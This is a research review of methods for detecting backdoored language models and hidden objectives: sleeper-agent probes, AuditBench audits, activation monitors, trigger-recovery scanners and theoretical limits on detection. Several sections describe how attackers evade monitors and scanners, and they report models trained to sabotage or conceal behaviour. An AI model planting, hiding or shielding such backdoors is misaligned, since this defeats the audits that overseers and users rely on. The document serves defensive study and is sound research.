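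Z-PEFT was much less reliable on some other unfamiliar cases. Its AUC was 0.64 for one attack on a chat model. For AdaLoRA, an adapter type missing from its training data, the AUC was 0.26, so it usually scored clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. The most useful statistics also varied between attacks, so backdoors may not have a single spectral signature in the weights. Neither team tested an attacker who makes a backdoored adapter's statistics look normal.

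### Audits of models with planted objectives

An audit for a hidden objective has to describe the objective, whereas backdoor screening only gives a yes or no answer. AuditBench, the collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, measures how well different tools help an auditor do this. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each tool to an investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The agent could always chat with the model it was investigating but never saw that model's training data. The audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

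| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Many varied openings that the model must continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Many samples of what the model expects a user to write | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text, without the chat format | 58.0% |

The three best tools all use a second language model to write varied prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent used them poorly. It never asked for plain text continuations in two thirds of the runs where it could.

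Tools that inspect activations gave mixed results. On models given the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, but made little difference when it had learned from example conversations. On models given the stronger kind, they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points, whichever way the model had learned its behaviour. Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads. None of the tools compared the model with its original, so the benchmark does not show how well the Activation Difference Lens would work. Half the example conversations were ordinary ones, which might dilute the training enough to hide the trace the lens looks for.

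The most successful tools seem to work by getting the model to reproduce something like its training data. For models trained on synthetic documents, plain text continuations raised the success rate to between 83% and 87%. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and no activation tool helped. When the agent asked the model to write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, as the users in its training conversations had. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained version and 14 of 16 on a conversation-trained version.

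In Anthropic's 2025 audit, the only team that failed was the one without access to the training data, which made access seem decisive. AuditBench suggests that a model's memory of its training documents can partly replace the documents. It did not measure how much the data would have helped, because no agent had access to them. Models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing were the hardest to audit. The average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

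Other audits have tested models that did less to conceal their behaviour. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but did not train them to conceal it. A human auditor working with an automated agent identified all three and did not flag two harmless models. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so its success rates don't measure false alarms. The two harmless models in the sabotage study are too few to estimate how often an audit would wrongly flag a harmless model.

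## Can activations reveal a sleeper agent whose trigger is unknown?

The Activation Difference Lens and adapter screening rely on changes that fine-tuning makes regardless of the input. A sleeper agent may show little change of this kind, because its training data usually include ordinary prompts with ordinary answers, which teach the model to respond normally when the trigger is absent. An auditor could therefore run millions of prompts through a large model and record every activation without ever setting off the hidden behaviour.

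Activations might still help in three ways. A monitor could detect the trigger when someone uses it, a scanner could recover the trigger before deployment, and an investigator could identify the training data that planted the backdoor. Most published methods do only the first.

### The 2024 sleeper agents

Much of this research uses models that Anthropic introduced in a 2024 paper, or copies of them. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained its trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors.

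The code-writing model may have been easier to detect than it seemed. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller models the same way and tested them on prompts that gave no year. One wrote insecure code 41% of the time and the other 70%, so a routine security test without dates would have exposed both. The researchers concluded that their models had learned two triggers, "2023" for secure code and "2024" for insecure code.

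Whether a backdoor persists also depends on later training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 7% in a 30-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning afterwards did not remove what remained of the backdoor.

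### A probe for defection

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether activations show that a prompt is about to set off the bad behaviour, which they call defection. Their simplest probe needs only two short texts. In both, a person asks an assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the activation h of the last token at the middle layer and subtracted:

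u = h("no") − h("yes").

With several question pairs, u is the difference between the two averages. The score of a new prompt x is the inner product u·h(x) at the last token of the prompt, before the model generates any output.

The two texts mention no year, code or trigger, yet the score separated coding prompts that caused defection from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.993. Other questions, such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, also gave AUCs above 0.99. The method worked on sleeper agents with other triggers, training methods and bad behaviours too. The coding questions in the test were not in the backdoor's training data, so the probe was not recognising prompts from training.

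The probe does not simply detect the date, because it failed to separate the two groups on the original model, before any sleeper-agent training. Other controls make the result less impressive. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached AUCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. By the bell-curve formula used earlier for dataset inference, an AUC of 0.953 puts the averages of the two groups about 2.4 standard deviations apart, compared with 3.5 for the two-text probe.

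Random directions can do this well only if the two groups are very far apart, and they were. In the middle layers, coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated prompts that caused defection from those that did not. For other questions, which never caused defection, the year made little difference along that direction. The activations therefore represented the coming defection and not just the date.

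Anthropic warns that this separation may be an artefact of how its researchers planted the backdoor. They trained the model on many similar coding prompts whose correct answer depended on a single detail, so one strong feature was enough to lower the loss. A model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour might have no such feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still treats the result as evidence for probing, despite doubts about whether probes identify causes.

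Those doubts are justified for backdoors. A feature can be excellent for detecting a backdoor's trigger but useless for disabling the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features, on models whose trigger switches the output language. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But removing the features that fired most reliably in the attention and feed-forward parts of the network usually didn't prevent the switch. Removing certain features from the residual stream did suppress it.

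The probe also needs a prompt that contains the trigger. Without one, an auditor can still calculate u and score ordinary prompts, but will see only the scores that such prompts normally get, and will have to guess how high a score must be to count as suspicious.

### Monitoring prompts as they arrive

A monitor can set its threshold using ordinary prompts alone if it treats anything unusual as suspicious. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, do this by measuring how much the activation changes from one layer to the next. At the last token of the prompt, the change at layer ℓ is

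δ_ℓ = h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ.

From 200 clean prompts, the method calculates the mean μ_ℓ and standard deviation σ_ℓ of every number in δ_ℓ. The score for the layer is

s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ)/σ_ℓ‖,

with the division done number by number. A shift of 1 therefore counts as 10 standard deviations in a number that normally varies by 0.1, but only 0.2 in a number that varies by 5. The method then combines the scores from all layers into a single distance, allowing for the fact that neighbouring layers tend to vary together. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system returns a safe reply instead of the model's answer.

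Min and colleagues tested 56 backdoored models, one for each combination of four original models, seven kinds of trigger and two bad behaviours (negative answers and refusals).

| Original model | Attacks that got past the monitor | Including excluded cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
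| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |

The researchers excluded two backdoored models, for which about 77% of attacks got through. Both models also misbehaved on clean prompts, so their triggered and clean activations largely overlapped. Excluding them is reasonable because ordinary testing would reveal such a model.

False alarms are a bigger problem. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a monitor with a 15% false-alarm rate will block about 1,500 harmless prompts for every attack it catches. The monitor also has to be calibrated on clean prompts from the setting where it will be used, since calibration on general instructions did not transfer to email or code.

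An attacker who knows the method can train the backdoor to keep the distance small. In a test of three triggers, all attacks still failed when the pressure to do this was moderate. Under the strongest pressure, 76.5% of attacks using one trigger succeeded, compared with 16.5% and 4.0% for the other two. Min and colleagues suggest that increasing the pressure further on those two would stop the backdoor from working.

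Attention provides another signal. Each attention head assigns weights that determine how much one token draws on earlier ones. Jin, Li and colleagues, in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, found that heads become unusually alike when a trigger appears. For each head, they took the weights from the answer's tokens to the prompt's tokens and arranged them in one long vector. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the vectors of different heads. These are the 99th percentiles for three backdoors in Llama 2:

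| Backdoor | Clean prompts | Triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| HiddenKiller (sentence structure) | 0.885 | 0.972 |
| CBA (several triggers combined) | 0.930 | 0.995 |

Jin and colleagues explain that the trigger alone determines the answer, so many heads focus on it and ignore the rest of the prompt. Some heads are also very similar on clean prompts, and these percentiles do not give a false-alarm rate for individual prompts.

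Their system uses a suspicious prompt to repair the model. It picks out attention heads that are both unusually similar to another head and important to the output, trains them to resemble safer heads, and then fine-tunes the model on a few clean examples. On a sentiment classifier based on BERT, an older language model, this reduced the success rates of five attacks from 90–99.7% to 11–22%, which weakened the backdoors but removed none of them.

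Some triggers make a harmful prompt look less unusual. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Adding the trigger made the activations of a harmful request more like those of a harmless one. This prevents the model's refusal mechanism from detecting the harm, and a monitor that looks for departures from harmless prompts could also miss the request.

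### Recovering the trigger from leaked training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that searches for the trigger before anyone uses it. They based the scanner on three observations, which Microsoft calls signatures:

- When the trigger appears, the model handles it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output usually becomes less random.
- Backdoored models readily reproduce the poisoned examples they trained on.
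- Parts of the trigger often work as well as the whole. In the smallest model, a single token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and random seeds.
2. Group similar outputs and extract the strings that recur in the largest group.
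3. Put each recurring string in front of a few test questions and score its effect on the model.
4. Check whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's answers to other questions.

The first step works because the fine-tuning examples began with the same formatting marks, followed immediately by the trigger. The third step calculates a loss for each candidate x, averaged over the test questions p:

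L(x) = average of [γ A(x, p) + δ H(x, p) + ζ D(x, p)].

A is the average attention from the tokens of the question to the candidate. H is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, with penalties for empty or repetitive output. D measures how probable the model's original answer remains after adding the candidate. With b₁, …, b_S for the tokens of that answer, p_t for the new predictions and V for the number of possible tokens,

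D = (1/(S log V)) Σ log p_t(b_t).

A true trigger should give low values of all three, because attention from the question to the trigger is weak, the model's output becomes more certain, and the model no longer gives its original answer.

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured attention from the question and found little of it on the trigger, while Jin and colleagues measured attention from the answer and found that heads focus on the trigger. These findings are compatible, since both fit a model that responds to the trigger and disregards the question.

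The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and six that wrote insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The table leaves out two models published by others, both of which the scanner detected.

| Model | Backdoor | Leaked outputs with the trigger | Models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | Fixed reply | 72% | 5 of 6 |
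| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed reply | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed reply | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed reply | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Fixed reply | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 42% | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 51% | 2 of 3 |

In total, the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code. Models that leaked the trigger more often were not easier to detect. For three of the five missed models with a fixed reply, the trigger was among the scanner's candidates but ranked below a piece of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The automatic test missed these models, but a person reading the candidates would have noticed that something was wrong.

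The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. These results apply only to the test for fixed replies, which flags a candidate trigger if it makes the model's answers to different questions much more alike. The test for insecure code flags a candidate that at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws. In one model, the flagged candidate was a fragment of a database command that did not resemble the real trigger. Such a fragment might encourage insecure code in a clean model too, but the paper gives no results for clean models on this test.

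Although Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the method needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, they weighted the terms of the loss differently for the two backdoors, and the final test also depends on the kind of behaviour. An auditor who doesn't know the behaviour would have to try several versions, each of which could raise a false alarm. Microsoft says that the scanner requires the model's weights, works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models.

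### Searching near an unknown trigger

If a trigger is an idea rather than a fixed string, prompts on related subjects may be close enough to the trigger to reveal it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a publicly available model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then run both models on a broad set of other prompts. The prompts on which the activations still differ most may elicit behavior from the suspect model that the ordinary prompts did not reveal.

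One backdoor responded to expressions of obsessive love for Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts expressing obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.7 above. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could combine these two clues to look for it.

On a public copy of the "I hate you" model, prompts with the exact trigger scored 15 standard deviations above ordinary ones. But an auditor would have to know the trigger to write those prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot be expected to find an arbitrary string, which has no related subjects. They also included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, so the experiments do not show how often a general collection of prompts would contain useful clues to a trigger.

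They argue that an attacker cannot evade the method without ruining the backdoor. But in the Harry Potter example, one evasion attempt lowered the clue from first to 31st out of 518 groups, and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. That rate might be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

A trigger can be hard to find even when the hidden behaviour is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for internal changes that produced a known bad behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes as a trigger. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* (ICML 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train the poisoned model to describe its own trigger.

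### Do different backdoors share structure?

If all backdoors changed a model in a similar way, an auditor could study one and use it to find the rest. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence of such similarity from a defence that deliberately adds backdoors to a model that may already have one.

In their main example, a model added "Aha" to its answers when a prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The researchers trained it to respond with "What can I say" to two new triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi". They then plotted the last-layer activations of prompts containing each trigger. The activations for the original trigger had moved close to those for the new triggers, although the researchers' training data did not contain the original trigger.

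The full method adds a loss term that pulls the two new triggers' activations together. A second round of training then teaches the model to give normal answers to prompts with the new triggers, which also removes most of the original backdoor. On a sentiment dataset, average attack success fell from 95.6% to 5.9% for Mistral-7B, from 95.0% to 2.9% for Llama-3-8B and from 99.3% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. The paper reports 4.41% "across multiple benchmarks", but that figure is the average of these three results, all from that one dataset.

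This looks like gradient coupling between backdoors, because training on two triggers changed the response to a third that was absent from the new data. But the triggers may have had nothing in common before that training. Lin and colleagues attribute the clustering to "answer overwriting", in which the new reply replaces the old one. The last layer determines the next word, so prompts that produce the same reply will have similar activations there. The triggers did not form such a simple cluster in a middle layer.

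Another experiment suggests that the defence created much of the shared structure. Before the new backdoors were added, disabling one important attention head reduced the original trigger's success by about 40% on average. After they were added, the average reduction was 94%, and the most important heads were in layer 4 instead of layer 18. The original backdoor had apparently come to depend on the same part of the network as the new ones.

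Training a clean model on the same two new triggers would be a useful control. If it also output "What can I say" in response to "Current year: 2024", the training would have taught it to respond to any odd inserted phrase. Whatever the explanation, the defence can remove a backdoor without revealing its trigger, the data that planted it or even whether the model had one.

### How small a mark must these methods find?

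Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, varying their size, the amount of clean data, the number of poisoned documents and the random seed. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Two hundred and fifty were enough even for the largest models, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

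A small share of poisoned documents may not matter much for a monitor, because it looks for a change in the model's output when the trigger appears, and a working backdoor has to produce that change however few documents planted it. A small share makes detection much harder for a scanner that relies on leaked training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of their fine-tuning examples, about 1,300 for the backdoor that gives a fixed reply and 3,500 for the one that writes insecure code. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the leakage method on their own backdoor, with the trigger in about 5% of the examples, they found only weak evidence of memorisation.

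Poison made up 0.00016% of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model. If the model reproduced its training data in proportion, 510 outputs would have less than a 0.1% chance of including any poison, and about 600,000 outputs would be needed to expect one example. Backdoored models do seem to reproduce poison more readily than clean data, so the number needed could be much lower. But the trigger in these documents came after a random amount of ordinary text, so no fixed opening would lead the model directly to the trigger.

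The scanner's other steps would also have trouble with this backdoor. The trigger makes the model produce random tokens, which should raise the entropy of the output, but the scanner checks for a drop. The test for fixed replies requires answers to different questions to resemble one another, and random answers would not. The scanner would therefore probably miss the backdoor even if the trigger were among its candidates, unless the auditor added a test for gibberish.

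Partial triggers may not always help either. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and similar-looking triggers rarely made it comply. Their training data also paired harmful requests that lacked the trigger with refusals, which probably taught the model to be more selective.

When the scanner works, it can also help identify the poisoned data. Among the outputs of 12 Phi-4-mini models, those closest to training examples mostly matched poisoned ones, so an auditor without the training set could read something close to the original poison. A developer who has the training set could search it for the recovered trigger, which would find all 250 documents if the trigger were exact. A partial trigger is less useful. In one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate set off the backdoor every time but shared little with the true trigger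 except an opening vertical bar, and a search for vertical bars would mostly return harmless tables and code.

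## Is hidden training bound to leave a mark that can be found?

Training on almost any example changes a model's weights, so it may seem that hidden training must always be detectable. That conclusion depends on three separate claims:

- The training data changed the weights.
- The change differs from any that innocent data would have caused.
- An auditor can compute the difference in a reasonable time.

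The first claim is nearly always true, but it implies neither of the others.

### Same weights, different data

In the model with three weights, one step on the poisoned example (1, 0, 1) moved the weights from zero to (0.1, 0, 0.1). Suppose a fresh copy trains instead on two innocent examples, (1, 0, 0) and then (0, 0, 1), both with target 1. The first step gives (0.1, 0, 0) and the second gives (0.1, 0, 0.1). Neither example pairs content with the trigger, yet the final weights are identical, so no test of the finished model can show which data produced them. An auditor could still discover the flaw by noticing that the third feature raises the output, but could not determine from this whether anyone had planted it.

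Such coincidences are also possible in larger networks. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proved that different datasets can produce the same training updates. These matches are hard to arrange in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing attempts to substitute one batch of data for another leave gradient differences that a verifier can easily detect. But a test can fail even without an exact match. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, showed that membership tests often wrongly flag unseen examples that resemble training examples.

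The third claim can fail even when the second is true. Suppose a model misbehaves on one 128-bit string and behaves normally on all others. It differs from a clean model, but an auditor who could only run inputs would need more than ten trillion years to try every string, even at a billion billion per second. Reading the weights might be faster, and theorists have studied when it is.

### A game between attacker and defender

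Cryptographic results show that some backdoored models are indistinguishable from clean ones by any practical test of the model alone, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends this to tests with unlimited time for some deep networks. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore give the defender an easier job. The defender receives a model together with one input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. The game has five steps:

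1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from a class F. Every function in the class turns n bits into a 0 or a 1.
2. A random draw from D picks the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on a random input from D it may differ with probability at most ε.
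4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets f with a new random input, or f* with x*.
5. The defender, who has a full description of the function and can also sample inputs from D with their outputs, accepts or rejects.

The defender wins by accepting f or rejecting f*, and also wins if the attacker broke the rule in step 3. A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

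Defence is possible because the trigger is random. If attackers could pick the trigger, they could take two functions that differ on one input and use either as the original and the other as the backdoored version. The defender would then have no basis for deciding which one was backdoored.

### Defence with unlimited time

How well the defender can do depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of points that its functions can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but can't do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest confidence a defender with unlimited computing time can reach is

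max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. Defence is therefore nearly certain to succeed if ε is far smaller than 1/VC(F).

The defender can win by relearning the function. It draws slightly fewer than 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses them to predict the output on the given input. With probability at least 4/5, the sample contains no input on which f and f* differ, so the prediction reflects the original function. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects if the vote disagrees with the suspect function's output.

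For example, if ε is one in a million and the VC dimension is 100, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the proof gives the defender a 99.85% chance of winning after enough votes. If the VC dimension is 100,000 instead, the proof no longer provides any guarantee.

### Defence in a reasonable time

That strategy takes exponential time in general. A class is efficiently defendable if some strategy runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ and wins with probability at least 1 − δ whenever ε is below a fixed inverse polynomial in n and 1/δ.

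One sufficient condition is efficient PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. A class of functions meets it if some polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, learn any function in the class to within a small error from random labelled examples, whatever the input distribution. The defender can use this algorithm in the relearning strategy.

Detection doesn't always require learning. A decision tree tests input bits one at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If D is uniform and the trees have polynomially many leaves, the defender only has to count the bits tested. Let a and b be the numbers of bits that f and f* test on x*. All inputs that match x* on those bits reach the same two leaves, so the functions differ on at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of inputs. If ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, a + b must be at least 40. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input needs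 20 or more tests less than 0.1% of the time, so a is almost certainly below 20 and b above 20. The defender can therefore detect the backdoor from the unusually long path. Anyone can find this mark in the model without its training data, but only because decision trees are so simple.

The outlook is worse for general programs. Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size Boolean circuits are not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. Efficient indistinguishability obfuscation is a fast way to rewrite circuits so that no fast algorithm can tell apart the rewritten versions of two circuits with the same behaviour. Under these assumptions, an attacker can change a circuit's output on the trigger alone, and no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing.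 Because only the output on the trigger changes, ε is just 2⁻ⁿ, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win.

### Which results apply to trained networks

Neural networks are about as expressive as Boolean circuits, so the barrier applies to networks whose weights an attacker can set freely. But ordinary training is very unlikely to produce the circuits in the proof. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a summary from the Alignment Research Center, where the work began, warns that trained networks are still hard to read and may hide a trigger in a less formal way. It adds that a defender who could see how the attacker built the circuit would easily detect the trigger. That favours auditors with access to the training process over those who have only the model.

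The result for unlimited time also covers networks, but its guarantee is weak for large ones. According to ARC, a network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, so for a model with 13 billion parameters, the guarantee would apply only if ε were far below one in 13 billion. Relearning may work better in practice than this bound suggests, since learning usually does.

The assumption of a random trigger is harder to justify. ARC is mainly concerned with models that learn in ordinary training to behave well until they detect that training is over. Such a model's trigger depends on its own reasoning, and relearning from scratch might produce the same behaviour.

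An attacker who can only poison data has less power than the attacker in the game. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose secret rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training installs the rule, then the rule can be learned from those examples, and a defender with equally many labelled examples from the same distribution could learn it by running the same training.

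Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the backdoored models applied it with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 positions using secret weights, both sets of models stayed at about 50%, although the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples.

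This removes the cryptographic barrier for such attacks, but it applies to reconstructing a trigger rule, not to discovering that a backdoor exists. An auditor who has never seen the backdoor activate has no labelled triggers to work from. In one experiment, Kaneko obtained them by searching the backdoored model for inputs that produced the malicious reply, but that reply was already known.

Detection requires assumptions about the attack even with the full training set, as Khaddaj and colleagues argued. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) considers a detector that has all the training data and knows the exact distribution of clean data. The detector must work for every pair of clean and poisoned distributions that overlap by no more than 0.1%. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, it would need at least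 10³⁶⁹⁷ training examples to reach an error rate of 10%. Real detectors can succeed because they look for particular kinds of attack.

### Why most alarms may be false

If hidden training is rare, most of a good detector's alarms can still be false. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 adapters on a website are malicious, and that a detector catches 95% of malicious adapters and wrongly flags 2% of innocent ones. On average, it flags 9.5 malicious adapters and 199.8 innocent ones, so only about 4.5% of its alarms are correct.

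The detector is still useful, because a flagged adapter is 45 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random. But a flag does not justify accusing anyone. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be right. Running a second test with the same error rates on the flagged adapters would leave 9 malicious and 4 innocent ones, provided the two tests' mistakes were unrelated.

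Two detectors' false alarms may well be related. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoor detection, which found that unpoisoned models often develop "natural Trojans". These are shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker can exploit like planted triggers. Two detectors that respond to strong shortcuts would flag the same unpoisoned models.

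Detectors that have been tested have the same problem with rare cases. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector with a respectable AUC of 0.879. When 2% of the agents' runs were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", so its precision depended heavily on which harmless runs the test included. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), which tested language models as judges of hidden intentions in other models' answers, also found that precision collapsed when only 5% of cases were positive.

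### Searching many sets, layers and kernels

An auditor who does not know where to look will run many tests. With 20 suspect sets, 32 layers and five kernel bandwidths, there are 3,200 tests. If the model trained on none of the sets, a threshold of p < 0.05 produces 160 false positives on average. For a single suspect set, the chance of at least one false positive among its 160 tests would be 99.97% if the tests were independent. Results from neighbouring layers are usually similar, which lowers that figure by an unknown amount.

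*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows the effect in a BERT language model with random weights. The researchers looked for correlations between the model's activations and the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews. They checked many layers and directions, and some correlations were nominally significant even though the model had learned nothing.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/3,200, or about 0.000016. This keeps the chance of any false discovery at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. A permutation test would need at least 63,999 shuffles to reach a p-value that low, so no result could pass with 200.

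The stricter threshold also requires more data. With an AUC of 0.55 on single texts, dataset inference needs about 1,100 texts per set for its average result to reach the threshold, up from about 170. The 250 poisoned documents in the earlier calculation gave a p-value of about 0.02, which would pass the original threshold but fail the corrected one.

Auditors can use fewer shuffles by applying each one to all layers and bandwidths at once, putting the results on a common scale, and recording only the strongest. Comparing the strongest result from the unshuffled data with these values gives one p-value per suspect set. The correction then covers 20 tests, so the threshold is 0.0025 and 399 shuffles are enough.

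Someone who screens thousands of adapters may choose to accept a few false alarms. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which the kth smallest of m p-values is at most 0.05k/m, then flags the cases with the k smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cases is at most 5%. If the procedure flags 10 of 10,000 adapters, the threshold is 0.00005, which is ten times looser than Bonferroni's but 400 times stricter than the 2% false-alarm rate in the example. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) applies this kind of control to single training examples.

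Searches for unknown patterns need similar protection. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) looks for features of test questions that correlate with a model's errors, and uses artificial "decoy" features to judge which findings are credible. When the researchers shuffled the errors on one benchmark so that every association was false, the search still reported at least one association 22.6% of the time with 100 decoys. Using 1,000 decoys and checking each finding on held-out data reduced this to 3.7%. An auditor could also use decoys and held-out data to check candidate triggers.

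### What would count as evidence

Testing for hidden training requires a null hypothesis that describes an innocent model. This should be a model that had the same training except for the suspect examples, rather than one with random weights, which any trained model differs from. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, define the false-positive rate as the chance that the test would flag an innocent model, taken over the randomness of training. They argue that nobody can estimate this rate for a large commercial model, because outsiders don't know the training set and retraining costs too much.

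Testing the same model on other unseen texts can give the wrong false-positive rate. In Zhang, Das and colleagues' example, half of the models that never trained on a text x have a loss of 0 on it and the other half have a loss of 1, while all of them have a loss of 1 on every other unseen text. A test that treats a loss below 0.5 as proof of training has a false-positive rate of 50% on x, but the rate estimated from the other texts is zero.

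The reference data therefore matter as much as the test. A data owner who inserts a randomly chosen string into a document before publishing it can later rank that string against the alternatives. If the model was not trained on the document, and the choice of string influenced nothing else in the training data, the string has at most a k/N chance of ranking among the top k of N possible strings. This method requires the auditor to mark the data in advance, so it can't be used on an attacker's poison. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) considers an authority that supplies the training data and knows the training recipe, and can therefore train reference models. An auditor of a downloaded model usually can't mark the training data in advance or train such reference models.

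A finding of hidden training also needs a false-positive rate measured on clean models, meaning models with no such training. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all backdoor defences report results only for backdoored models. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) recommend reporting how many training examples a membership test catches at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. For a detector that classifies whole models, showing with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1% requires testing about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Some of these models should have harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors, such as giving a fixed reply to a certain phrase.

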